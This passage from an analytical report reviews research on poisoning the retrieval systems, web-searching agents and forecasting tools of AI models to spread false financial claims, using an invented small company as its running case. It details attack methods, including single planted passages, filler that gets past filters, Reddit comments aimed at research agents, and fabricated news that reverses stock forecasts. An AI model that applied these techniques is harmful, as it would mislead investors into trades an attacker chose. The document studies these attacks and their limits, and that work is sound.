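| Collection | PoisonedRAG: retrieval score | PoisonedRAG: success | CorruptRAG: retrieval score | CorruptRAG: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 62% | 0.95 | 88% |
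| Medium expansion | 0.48 | 11% | 0.40 | 50% |
| Large expansion | 0.19 | 3% | 0.17 | 20% |

Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute the drop from the original 97% to 62% mainly to the different language model. In the medium expansion, PoisonedRAG's retrieval score halved but its success rate fell by more than four fifths. The correct passages apparently both pushed planted texts out of the top five and made the model less likely to rely on those that remained.

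This protection would be strong for a question such as who runs a large company, because thousands of pages give the answer. It would be weak for Larkmoor, because the true answer is that no utility signed a contract, and people rarely write about contracts that nobody signed. The index might hold plenty of text about Larkmoor but no passage that contradicts the post.

In the benchmark, attacks were also less effective in longer conversations, where the system rewrites each question before searching. Systems that search only when the model seems to need help were more resistant too, since they often skipped the search. That protection is less useful for financial news, which the model has to look up. Some defences had almost no effect, while the most effective one cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to 5%.

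### Attacks with one text, and attacks built for real systems

Planting five texts that all match one question takes some effort, and together they may look suspicious. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which introduced CorruptRAG, argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among the retrieved texts. CorruptRAG was designed to need only one text per question, but its near-perfect retrieval score in the benchmark implies that Zhang, Xin and colleagues planted about five for this attack too. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduced another single-text attack, AuthChain, which supports the false answer with invented authorities.

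*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) used one text of at most 100 words that mentions the correct answer and explains it away as a mistake. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used one text, which describes a made-up series of events to explain why the old answer no longer holds.

In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) went back to planting several texts per question and mixed each false claim with harmless material to get past filters. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write texts that still work when the system splits documents or the user rewords the question.

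In all the tests below, the attacker knew the question and could add text to the collection, but had no access to the target system. Some attackers practised on their own substitute models.

| Study | Planted texts per question | Test collection | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | 1 | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO | 83.5% average on four cheaper models; 53.2% on four frontier models |
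| Lu and colleagues | 1 | Samples of the same three sets, with 115 to 9,139 genuine passages | 61–91% on four small open models |
| Jung and colleagues | 10 | HotpotQA | 61.8% on GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over defences |
| Hu and colleagues | 1 | Questions about Harry Potter | 88% on Llama 3 8B; 54% for the next-best attack |

ToxicRAG's figures warrant the most caution. Lu and colleagues planted 100 texts, one per question, in a single index. For Natural Questions, that index held at most 127 genuine passages, so almost half of it was planted. Success was lowest, at 61–63%, on MS-MARCO, where planted texts made up about 1% of the index. In tests on HotpotQA with up to 100,000 genuine passages, ToxicRAG's success varied less with index size than that of one version of CorruptRAG.

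Each ToxicRAG result comes from a single run. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time in the main experiment but 71% in a later test with apparently the same settings. That 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the next-best attack, which was at most 11 points, so the lead may be partly luck. The comparison does confirm that PoisonedRAG depends on planting several texts per question, since it succeeded 22–46% of the time with only one.

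The DenialRAG experiments cover a better range of models, and no attack was best on all of them. On GPT-5.5, DenialRAG averaged only 39.7%, while CorruptRAG reached 76%, 91% and 69% on the three question sets.

Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training, but has more difficulty with a claim that the facts have since changed. If they are right, this is a problem for financial tools, because market news consists largely of claims that something has changed. A model trained last year can't use its training to check whether Larkmoor signed a contract last week. No one has tested this with company news.

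In another test, Zhurekbay and colleagues always put the planted text in the prompt, so they measured only whether models adopted it. They varied the total number of passages from one to 20, and two small models still gave the false answer 83–93% of the time. Extra passages protected the model in the benchmark, but those passages stated the correct answer, while this test added whatever ranked next. Retrieving more text seems to help only if some of it addresses the claim.

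### Cut documents and reworded questions

A planted text can also fail because of how the operator splits documents into passages. If a split falls in the middle of the text, the words that match the question may end up in one passage and the false claim in another. The retriever then finds the passage without the claim, or misses the claim because its passage no longer resembles the question.

Hu and colleagues found that such splitting made earlier attacks much less effective, and argue that researchers had missed this because they used very short documents. Forum posts are also very short. If an operator stores each post separately, a 40-word comment fits within a single 128-token chunk, the size Hu and colleagues used. Splitting offers more protection when the operator joins the posts in a thread before cutting it.

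Attackers also have to guess the investor's wording. In the Confundo experiments, rewording the questions reduced the success of earlier attacks by 40–50%, but reduced Confundo's by only 7%. In earlier tests by Zou and colleagues, rewording reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%. They planted five texts per question, which probably made some more likely to match the reworded version.

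### Who can add text to the collection?

Every attack here starts with the planted text already in the collection, or certain to enter it. Lu and colleagues state that whether real systems allow this is outside the scope of their work. For a real system, the equation needs another factor:

P(success) = P(indexed) × P(retrieved | indexed) × P(adopted | retrieved)

The experiments set P(indexed) to one, meaning the planted text is always in the index. Zou and colleagues justify this with Carlini and colleagues' estimate of how much of Wikipedia an attacker could edit. That is reasonable for a system built on a copy of Wikipedia, but it is weak evidence about a financial one. Zhurekbay and colleagues list other routes into an index, including public web pages, uploaded files, imported third-party documents and company wikis.

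A bank's curated research library would be the hardest target. FinSage's FinanceBench test, for example, uses 83 documents chosen because they contain the answers to a set of questions about listed companies. A forum user can't add to such a library, so P(indexed) is practically zero for an ordinary Reddit account, and a 90% success rate after indexing makes no difference. An attacker would need an employee, a compromised data supplier, or a company willing to put a false statement in its own filing. A forum rumour could still get in indirectly if one of the bank's analysts repeated it in a research note.

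The situation is almost the reverse for a vendor's index of forum posts, where P(indexed) depends mainly on whether moderators or the vendor's own checks remove the post before the system copies it. Once indexed, a post about a heavily discussed company would compete with thousands of others for a few places, while a post about Larkmoor would have few competitors. The studies do not estimate P(indexed) for a commercial index of this kind.

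A mixed index holds filings and news alongside posts. *FinDER* (2025), a dataset for testing financial retrieval, describes systems that combine news, filings and knowledge bases, though it doesn't mention forums. If an operator adds posts to such a collection and orders everything by similarity alone, a post can rank above an annual report, as in the Larkmoor example. The annual report may give the model some evidence against the false claim. But an investor who knows the tool reads filings may trust its answer more, even when it came from a post. The operator can reduce the risk by searching posts separately, or by using them only for questions about what people are saying.

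### No test on financial questions

None of these attack studies used a financial question set. Zou and colleagues mention a false claim that a company faces bankruptcy, and Hu and colleagues list financial analysis among the uses of RAG, but neither group tested such a case. Most of the questions in these studies had short factual answers.

Two well-known sets of financial questions were available. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) uses FinQA, a set of expert-written questions about public financial reports that often require arithmetic. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) uses FinanceBench's 150 public questions, one of which asks for the packaging company Amcor's net accounts receivable at the end of its 2020 financial year. Both studies examine ordinary errors, with no attacker.

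Running the attacks on these sets would show whether a planted post can override a number in a company's accounts, but not whether it can make a system report news that never happened, because the answers to these questions are all in the filings. A test of the Larkmoor case would need questions about recent events, a collection that includes real forum threads, and some questions whose true answer is that nothing happened.

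Investors also ask for opinions, such as whether a stock is worth buying, and an experiment can't check these against a single correct answer. The closest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who planted texts to make answers about public controversies more negative. Without planted text, an automatic classifier labelled 6% of the answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as negative. Confundo raised this to 60%, while two earlier attacks designed for the same purpose reached at most 10%.

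## Can one comment steer an AI that searches the open web?

Search engines index huge numbers of forum threads, and almost anyone can comment on one, so an attacker can try to reach an AI that searches the open web without access to anyone's document store. But the attacker can't know what the AI will search for, so the AI may never find the thread. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measures how much of an obstacle this is for deep-research agents, which run many web searches on one question and write a report with citations. One of its 11 topics is which cryptocurrency to buy, which an investor might ask about.

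### Why different searches return the same pages

The researchers ran three open-source agents. STORM looks at a question from three perspectives and does three rounds of searches for each. Co-STORM has several agents search while discussing the question, and OmniThink breaks the subject into a tree of subtopics. All three searched Google and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

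An agent asked about cryptocurrencies might search for coins that suit beginners and then for coins with good long-term returns. Both searches go to the same search engine, which ranks many of the same pages highly for both. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman compared the agents to ten people who each run a Google search and read the first ten results. Those results often include forum threads when the subject is one that people mostly discuss with each other, such as how to cancel a broadband contract.

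The study calls the share of related questions for which an agent finds a given page the page's *recurrence*:

ρ_A(u; Q) = (1 / |Q|) × Σ 1(u ∈ R_A(q)), summed over every question q in Q

*Q* is a set of related questions, and |*Q*| is the number of questions in it. R_A(q) is the set of pages that agent *A* retrieves for question *q*. The term after the Σ equals 1 if page *u* is in that set and 0 if it isn't. If an agent retrieves a thread for 6 of 22 questions, the thread's recurrence is 6/22, or about 0.27. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions that compared a Roomba with a Dyson vacuum cleaner, so the video's recurrence was 1.

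| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses retrieved, all 176 questions | 2,200 | 5,007 | 1,043 |
| Share that were UGC | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| UGC pages found for two or more questions in a topic | 54 | 163 | 40 |
| The same, cancelling Comcast broadband | 20 | 48 | 8 |
| The same, choosing a cryptocurrency | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Reddit supplied 54% to 71% of each agent's UGC pages. The researchers counted eight platforms as UGC: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. X and StockTwits are not on the list, so the UGC figures leave out any traders' posts the agents found there.

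The choice of questions makes recurrence look higher than it would be for investors in general. Zhang and colleagues picked subjects on which they expected agents to use UGC, and had GPT-5.1 reword each starting question ten ways. All 22 cryptocurrency questions are versions of either what crypto to buy or which cryptocurrency is the best investment, so a page that helps with one should help with most of the others. Questions about a bank's dividend and a mining company's debts would presumably share far fewer pages.

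### Planting text in a simulator

The researchers considered it unethical to post false recommendations on the live web, so they altered the agents' search results instead. They first ran the questions normally and noted which UGC page each agent retrieved most often for each topic. They then reran the questions with GEOSTORM, a program that sits between the agent and the search engine. GEOSTORM added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the chosen page's text, but only when that page came up in the search results.

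For each run, the researchers recorded whether the agent received the altered text (exposure), whether its report cited the altered page (citation), and whether the report named the invented product (mention). As expected, no report named an invented product unless the agent had received the altered text.

| One altered page per topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
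| Citation | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mention, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mention, given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

For Co-STORM, the overall mention rate is the product of two numbers in the table:

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure) = 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307

The paper gives percentages instead of counts, but the percentages are consistent with 77 exposures and 39 mentions in 127 runs. If so, the 127 runs apparently leave out some of the 176 questions.

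The abstract overstates the result. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the product. The abstract's figure of 38–51% covers only runs with exposure to the planted text, and it measures how often reports named the product rather than how often they cited the text. A mention counts even if the report warns against the product.

Co-STORM adds every snippet it retrieves to the notes it writes from, so its citation rate is the same as its exposure rate. OmniThink keeps only the three passages most similar to each section of its report, which removed some of the planted text. Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the overall mention rates to 41% for Co-STORM, 46% for STORM and 33% for OmniThink.

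These rates depend on GEOSTORM adding the planted words to the search snippet every time, which a real commenter can't do. Reddit blocks the agents from opening its pages directly, so they normally read only that snippet of about 25 words under a search result. On the live web, the search engine chooses which few words of a long thread to show, and it may well leave out a new comment. The 60.6% therefore measures how often the page came up, and a real comment would probably reach the agent less often.

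A second test avoided this problem by giving the agents whole Reddit threads from an archive. The threads had a median length of around 1,000 words, and the researchers added about 130 words to the end of each. The planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. Both columns below use three altered pages per topic.

| | Snippets: mention given exposure | Full threads: mention given exposure | Snippets: mention, all runs | Full threads: mention, all runs |
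|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61.9% | 52.5% | 40.9% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 52.4% | 40.6% | 45.8% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 41.7% | 29.7% | 32.8% | 18.3% |

Once an agent had received the planted text, the surrounding thread lowered the mention rate by only 9 to 12 points. Overall mention rates fell further because agents received the text less often, with the largest drop for Co-STORM. The researchers point out that the end of a thread is the worst position for an attacker, since some agents cut long pages short.

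Neither test shows how often a comment on a live forum would succeed. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how quickly moderators delete such comments or how long search engines take to index them. They also chose their target pages from the agents' search records, whereas an attacker would have to guess what a commercial system would search for.

### An invented coin among real ones

The attack worked much less well on the cryptocurrency questions than on most other topics. The table gives the mention rates after exposure when one page was altered.

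| Topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside assistance | 66.7% | 100% | 45.0% |
| Dating apps | 72.7% | 81.8% | 40.0% |
| Choosing a cryptocurrency | 30.0% | 0% | 22.2% |
| Roomba or Dyson | 14.3% | 18.2% | no exposure |

In one successful run, GEOSTORM added a sentence praising an invented coin, BananaCoin, to the snippet of a Medium blog post. Co-STORM's report discussed Bitcoin and Ethereum, then presented BananaCoin as a newer option for coping with inflation and diversifying a portfolio. This would be harder outside the simulator because only the author of a Medium post can edit it. Other users can respond to the post, but a search engine might not show their responses in the snippet.

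The researchers suggest that an imaginary roadside service fits naturally into a discussion of such services, while a language model is more likely to reject an unfamiliar cryptocurrency. That is plausible, but the results allow other explanations. STORM cited the altered page in only 29% of the runs with exposure, and OmniThink in 22%. OmniThink may have discarded the sentence when it selected passages by similarity, before the sentence reached the model that writes the report. The vacuum cleaner questions had low rates too, probably because someone choosing between two named products isn't asking about a third.

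A later experiment in the same study is also evidence against a general distrust of unfamiliar products. After moderators of supplement forums reported that marketers were already trying to influence AI answers, the researchers planted text about a nonexistent compound and asked Co-STORM 460 questions about medical supplements. Co-STORM received the text in 99 runs and named the compound in 46 of them, or 46.5%. A model that distrusts unfamiliar products should be at least as likely to avoid a made-up medical compound as a made-up coin.

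The cryptocurrency rates come from very few runs. They are consistent with 3 mentions in 10 exposures for Co-STORM, none in 7 for STORM, and either 2 in 9 or 4 in 18 for OmniThink. If STORM's true rate were 30%, seven exposures would produce no mentions about 8% of the time. Rates can also change a lot between experiments. On the Comcast questions, Co-STORM's mention rate was 41% in the main experiment and 72% in a test of different text lengths, although both used one altered page and about 13 words.

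Together, the three systems still produced fewer mentions on cryptocurrency than chance would easily explain. At their average rates, 26 exposures would have produced about 12 mentions, but there were 5. The attack is probably weaker on this topic, but there are too few runs to say by how much, especially since each system saw the same page and much the same sentence every time.

Only one to three user-generated pages recurred in this topic, which limits an attacker's choice of targets, but one page can be enough. When Co-STORM ran all 22 questions, the chosen page came up in nearly half of them, and BananaCoin appeared in the report in about 14%.

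Larkmoor would probably seem less suspicious than BananaCoin, because it is supposed to be an existing company, and an agent that looked it up would find a ticker symbol, annual reports and years of routine news about water meters. But an agent asked which shares to buy would still have to choose Larkmoor over companies that many more articles recommend. It might also search company announcements for the utility contract and find nothing, although a missing announcement is easy to overlook.

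A question about Larkmoor itself would favour the attacker more. The agent would search for the company by name, find few pages, and might retrieve the same forum thread almost every time. Few people would ask such a question, but many of those who did would be considering buying the shares. Zhang and colleagues did not test existing companies or questions about a single investment. A useful follow-up study would plant the same claim about an invented company, an obscure listed one and a famous one, and compare the results.

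### What commercial systems cite

The researchers did not attack any commercial system, because altering its search results would have required posting on the live web. Instead, they asked Google's Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research the same 176 questions and counted the citations to user-generated content (UGC). UGC made up 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and 3 of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). In every topic, including cryptocurrency, Gemini cited at least one UGC page repeatedly. This suggests that a planted comment could reach Gemini, but the citation counts don't show how often Gemini would treat it as true.

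OpenAI's low figure is harder to interpret because an AI can retrieve a page without citing it. Linehan (2026), in *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)*, describes data about ordinary ChatGPT from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. ChatGPT retrieved about 16 million results through a separate Reddit feed and cited 1.93% of them. Reddit supplied 67.8% of all the pages that ChatGPT retrieved but didn't cite. Linehan adds that ChatGPT may never have opened many of these pages, so their influence is unclear.

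Results may also depend on whether a researcher uses a system through its programming interface or in a browser. AI Productivity's *AI Chatbots Cite Reddit 17-44% of the Time in Browsers* reports a test by Anthony Lee with 120 product questions. ChatGPT and Perplexity never cited Reddit when he used their programming interfaces, but Reddit appeared in 17–44% of responses in a browser. If OpenAI Deep Research behaves the same way, its 0.4% could understate what ordinary customers see.

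ChatGPT's citations of Reddit then fell sharply during 2026. Infobae's *Un análisis revela que ChatGPT cita cada vez menos a Reddit* (2026) reports Ahrefs data showing that about one in five ChatGPT answers in the United States cited Reddit in March, but only one in 43 did by late September. Promptwatch, another tracking company, saw Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations drop from 3.83% to 0.52% in August, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its data collection, but a fault is less likely because Ahrefs also measured a decline.

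ChatGPT may still be reading Reddit even though it cites the site less. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* describes two answers its writer recorded that August. For a question about customer-support software, ChatGPT fetched 84 Reddit pages out of 221 and cited none. For one about selling on Whatnot, a live-shopping marketplace, it fetched 48 out of 71, and six of its eight citations were to Reddit. The writer guesses that ChatGPT still favors forums when few other sites cover a subject. Two answers can't establish that, but if the guess is right, it would apply to many small stocks.

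Google's search results have changed as well. Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit Continues To Decline* (2026) reported in late November that Reddit was appearing for fewer and fewer Google searches. All three agents in the poisoning study searched through Google, so the same experiment might now find lower exposure.

Citation rates for other assistants vary with the product and the questions. Tinuiti's *AI Citation Trends Report* found that Reddit supplied more than 5% of ChatGPT's citations in January 2026 but only 0.1% of Gemini's. In the Cornell test, Reddit accounted for about 7% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, so the ordinary chatbot's figure is a poor guide to the research agent's. Perplexity stood out in the Tinuiti report, with 31% of its citations going to social media. But finance isn't among the report's nine product categories, which MediaPost lists.

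BrightEdge's *Reddit Citation Patterns in AI Search* found that finance questions accounted for 10% of ChatGPT's Reddit citations, but this figure doesn't show how many finance answers cite Reddit. Temso's *Investment Management AI Visibility Report (Q3 2026)* (2026) compared over 110,000 citations across ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two Google search products. No website ranked among the 20 most cited on all five, so a promoter would probably need different pages to reach different assistants.

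The available figure for StockTwits counts visits, not citations. Similarweb estimates that AI tools sent the site 51,800 visits in January 2026, 88% of them from ChatGPT. So ChatGPT was linking to StockTwits at least some of the time, but the visits don't show what people had asked. None of these measurements covers how often Grok uses posts on X to answer questions about stocks.

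## Does a fabricated article change an AI forecast about a stock?

Some investors will buy a stock if an AI assistant forecasts that its price will rise, so a promoter doesn't need the assistant to recommend it. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested whether one invented news report can change such a forecast. The attacker knows the question, such as what a stock will return over the next five days, and chooses whether to push the forecast up or down. The attacker then publishes a report of an event that never happened, without seeing the model, its prompt or its searches. In the Larkmoor case, this attacker would plant a news story about the utility contract instead of a forum post.

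### The questions and the planted reports

Zhang and Stadie assembled 183 stock questions for four dates between February and July 2026. Each requires a forecast of a stock's return over one or five days, its return after an economic event, or the gap between two stocks' returns. Another 308 yes-or-no questions about sports, politics and economic releases come from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi and from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems.

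For each date, the researchers froze an archive of genuine news from the previous two weeks, so no system could look up what happened next. The stock archives held about 3,000 passages of 220 words, and the others held about 4,000.

Language models that were not under test wrote the planted reports. The stock reports were 300–500 words long and described an event without giving a price or a forecast. The researchers kept a report only if it moved a separate screening model's forecast in the intended direction. The stock results therefore cover only reports that had already worked on one model, and a promoter's first attempt might do worse.

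The experiments used five models from five companies: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. The researchers ran them inside several forecasting systems, three of which matter most here:

- The single-retrieval system searches once, by keywords and embeddings together, and forecasts from five passages.
- The AIA Forecaster, from the hedge fund Bridgewater, runs ten agents that each make up to six searches. A supervisor reads their forecasts and can search again, but it replaces their average only when its confidence is high.
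- xAI's Grok system averages eight separate forecasts, each with up to six searches of its own.

Zhang and Stadie ran two versions of the attack. In the forced version, they put the report at the top of the text the system read. In the other, they added it to the archive and let the system search as usual.

### How often the forecast reversed

Their main measure is *reversal*, the share of forecasts that changed to the attacker's side after first pointing the other way:

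reversal = Pr[sign(y₁) = a | sign(y₀) = −a]

Here y₀ is the forecast without the report, y₁ is the forecast with it, and *a* is the direction the attacker wants (+1 for a rise, −1 for a fall). In one run, Grok forecast that Disney stock would rise 1.4% over five days. After it found an invented report of a regulator's fine, it forecast a 2.4% fall, which counts as a reversal.

| Stock questions | Reversal, report forced in | Report found by own search | Reversal, own search |
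|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 80% | 17% | 33% |
| AIA Forecaster | 54% | 88% | 33% |
| Grok system | 93% | 90% | 41% |

The forced results come from 100 questions and the others from 60 of those. The gap between 54% and 93% comes mostly from differences between models. The Grok system ran on Grok 4.20, while the other two rows pool results from Gemini, GPT and GLM. When all three systems ran on Grok 4.20, the forced reversal rates were 97%, 96% and 93%.

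The two figures of 33% have different causes. Some forecasts reverse by chance, because the model's output varies between runs and many stock forecasts are close to zero. Over all 183 questions, 20% of the single-retrieval system's opposing forecasts reversed even when its search had missed the report, so most of its 33% is noise. The AIA Forecaster usually found the report, and averaging ten agents should reduce the noise. The attack therefore probably accounts for most of its 33%.

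Multiplying the Grok system's first two figures gives 84%, about twice the 41% that Zhang and Stadie measured. The two probably differ because the 90% counts every run in which at least one of the eight forecasts found the report, even if the other seven did not. The 90% figure therefore makes the attack sound stronger than it was.

On the prediction-market questions, the same attack often worked better:

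| Reversal, own search | Sports | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 16% | 31% | 30% |
| AIA Forecaster | 22% | 63% | 46% |
| Grok system | 26% | 74% | 57% |

Chance explains less of these results, since only 5% of single-retrieval forecasts reversed when the model didn't read the report. On a small group of questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, the report reversed 88% of opposing forecasts when the model was forced to read it. But the single-retrieval system retrieved it only 5% of the time, because many genuine price reports ranked above it.

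The effect on stocks was also weaker at the longer forecast horizon. Zhang and Stadie tested forecasts for 37 stocks from ForecastBench, again forcing the report into the systems' input. Single-retrieval systems reversed 72% of opposing forecasts at seven days and 54% at thirty. For the Grok system, the rate dropped from 95% to 39%. This decline would matter little to a promoter who wants to sell within days.

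### Why a wider search finds the report

A system that searches more widely has more chances to find one particular page. If each search had an independent 16.7% chance of finding the report, ten searches would find it at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − 0.167)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

This figure is only an illustration, because real searches on one question overlap, but it is close to the 88% for the AIA Forecaster's ten agents.

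The researchers saw a similar effect when they varied the planted text. Adding seven paraphrases of the report raised the single-retrieval system's chance of finding any version from 21% to only 28%, because the copies competed in the same search. Four reports that covered the event from different angles, such as earnings or the wider economy, raised that chance from 25% to 59%. An agent that searches for a company's earnings, competitors and sector covers those angles itself, so an attacker needs to plant only one report.

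The type of search also affects how often a system finds the report. The 17% in the table is for the system that combines keywords with embeddings. On the full set of stock questions, that system found the report 15% of the time, while four other single-retrieval designs found it only 2–4% of the time. Better retrieval normally makes a forecaster more useful, so the operator has to weigh that benefit against a greater chance of retrieving fabricated reports.

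### What a genuine article does

Any new article, true or false, might change a forecast, so Zhang and Stadie also inserted a genuine article from the same fortnight that the system had not already found. They counted how often the decision changed between up, down and "no call", meaning a predicted move too small to act on. The genuine article changed 22% of decisions on stocks and the fabricated one changed 64%. The median forecast moved by 0.2 percentage points with the genuine article and by 1.0 with the fabricated one.

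This shows that the content of the report matters far more than the presence of an extra document. It doesn't show that models respond more strongly to false news than to true news, because the fabricated reports described major events that all pointed in a chosen direction, and they had passed a test for moving forecasts that the genuine articles had not. A true report of a large fine should also lower a forecast, so the model's response was sensible given the bad evidence it received.

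The attack also worked on forecasts that were not near zero to begin with. On 83 questions where the original forecast opposed the report and was large enough to act on, one forced report reversed 76% of forecasts, and adding two more reports made no difference.

A language-model judge found that 95% of the single-retrieval system's written explanations relied on the invented event, and only 6% expressed any doubt that it was real. The AIA supervisor identified thin sourcing in 29% of attacked runs, but its own forecast replaced the agents' average in only 10 of 300 runs. Retrieval had less effect in *AutoRedTrader* (2026), a test on Bitcoin trading, where the retrieval measure reached 69% but only 27% of decisions changed.

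### How average accuracy hides the attack

An attack can change a system's forecasts without making them less accurate, so an operator who tracks accuracy may not notice it. Suppose a system answers 200 questions about whether a stock will rise or fall, and is right half the time. An attacker plants a report for each question without knowing what will happen, so the reports are also right half the time. After the attack, 85% of the forecasts follow the reports, but about half are still right.

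| | Correct when the attacker is right (100 questions) | Correct when the attacker is wrong (100 questions) | Total correct | Forecasts on the attacker's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| With reports | 85 | 15 | 100 | 170 |

Accuracy stays at 50% as the number of forecasts that follow the attacker rises from 100 to 170. If *f* is the share that follow the attacker, accuracy is 0.5*f* + 0.5(1 − *f*), which equals 0.5 for any *f*.

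With the fabricated report forced into the model's input, accuracy on the 183 stock questions went from 48% to 52%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 46% to 86% where the report's direction turned out to be right, and fell from 50% to 15% where it turned out to be wrong. A user who traded on these forecasts would usually have traded in the direction the attacker chose.

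The attack stays hidden only because the forecasts were already no more accurate than chance. If a system were normally right 70% of the time, the attack would lower that to about 50%, and the operator would notice if it covered enough questions. An attacker who targets a single stock wouldn't change the average accuracy of either system much. On the stock questions, the average size of the error grew by 0.27 percentage points, which is hard to spot when the returns themselves are several percent.

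### Two reports that contradict each other

Zhang and Stadie also tried to make forecasts uncertain by planting two reports that pointed in opposite directions. On 41 stock questions, 68% of the original single-retrieval forecasts were too small to act on. Planting one report cut that share to 30%. Adding the opposing report left it at 31% instead of raising it as intended, and the median forecast was almost twice its original size.

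The second report did take away the attacker's control. Forecasts followed the first report 86% of the time when it was alone, but only 44% of the time when both were present. The order of the reports sometimes decided the result. One model originally forecast a 0.6% gain for Texas Instruments. It forecast a 4.0% gain when an invented supply deal was listed above an invented lawsuit, and a 6.5% loss when the order was reversed.

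The written explanation mentioned the conflict in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction. This is partly because the prompt told the model never to refuse a numeric answer. But the prompt also warned that the evidence might be unreliable, and the model could have answered with a number near zero. The AIA Forecaster was a little more cautious. With both reports present, 61% of its forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 54% with one report and 76% with none. A program that reads only the number would miss the conflict, which an investor might notice in the explanation.

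### From a frozen archive to the live web

The AIA and Grok results come from versions that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt from published descriptions, not from the companies' own systems. Stadie did know the AIA Forecaster well, having co-authored its technical report. The rebuilt versions searched the frozen archive instead of the web and left out the Grok system's search of posts on X, the most direct route for social media text. Zhang and Stadie also placed every report in the archive themselves, whereas a live search index would hold far more competing text and might never include the report.

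Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran a similar attack on a much larger archive at about the same time. They used 17.4 million news articles and 500 ForecastBench questions with known outcomes. Each search covered articles from the 60 days before the forecast, perhaps two million of them. Their forecasters ran on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, much smaller than commercial models.

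In the basic system, one planted article moved 56% of the eligible forecasts from below 50% to above it, five moved 74%, and ten moved 89%. Rerunning the system with no planted article moved 12%, and adding five balanced articles on the same subject moved 30%, so extra text of any kind explains part of the effect. Five false articles raised the forecast probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%, but it did not become insolvent.

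Lu and Zhang's system found the planted articles 84% of the time, so a large archive doesn't protect a forecast by itself. Zhang and Stadie's embedding-only search found theirs 2% of the time in a tiny archive. The questions probably explain much of this difference. Few genuine articles address whether Tether will become insolvent, but almost any article about Disney is relevant to Disney's stock return next week. Lu and Zhang's system also ran several searches and kept 20 results instead of five.

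Lu and Zhang gave one forecaster a more cautious prompt and let it keep only the most relevant articles, at most five. Its normal forecasts improved, but the planted articles shifted its probabilities further. They matched the question so closely that they passed the relevance check more easily than genuine news did, and so made up a larger share of the articles it kept.

Lu and Zhang scored forecasts by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower scores are better. Pushing the stricter system towards "yes" worsened its score from 0.184 to 0.432. Pushing it towards "no" slightly improved it to 0.177, because 85% of the questions resolved as "no".

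### Do forum posts carry less weight than news?

Both studies planted news articles, so their results carry over to forum posts only if models treat the two alike. Lu and Zhang labelled the same articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or outlets common in the archive. The average shift was almost the same for all three labels (0.215, 0.212 and 0.214). But their system reduces each article to bullet points before forecasting, which may remove the publisher's name. They also didn't test text labelled as a forum post or written like one.

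Models favour official sources when two sources disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of tables with conflicting facts about invented people, companies and places. Eleven of the 13 preferred government and newspaper sources to named individuals and social media users. But when the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 preferred it to the government's. The models still preferred the government when one table named two users, so the repeated text mattered more than the number of people behind it. A forum rumour copied from thread to thread could benefit in the same way, although these were multiple-choice tests with no financial questions.

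In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models invented documents in the style of particular websites and told them to ignore untrustworthy sources. When a *New York Times*-style article contradicted a Reddit-style post, OpenAI's o3 failed to give the newspaper's answer in 5% of cases and the older GPT-4o in 34%. In another task, the post added a fact that the article didn't mention. Four commercial models included that fact in 63–87% of their summaries, and o3 had the highest rate, even though it had done better than GPT-4o on the contradictions. Wording may also matter. Wang and Saxena found that removing a named source or an urgent tag, without changing the claim, could cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 0%.

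A preference for newspapers therefore helps most when a newspaper has covered the subject, which is unlikely for an invented contract at a company as small as Larkmoor.

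## Does planted text change trades, and what does it cost?

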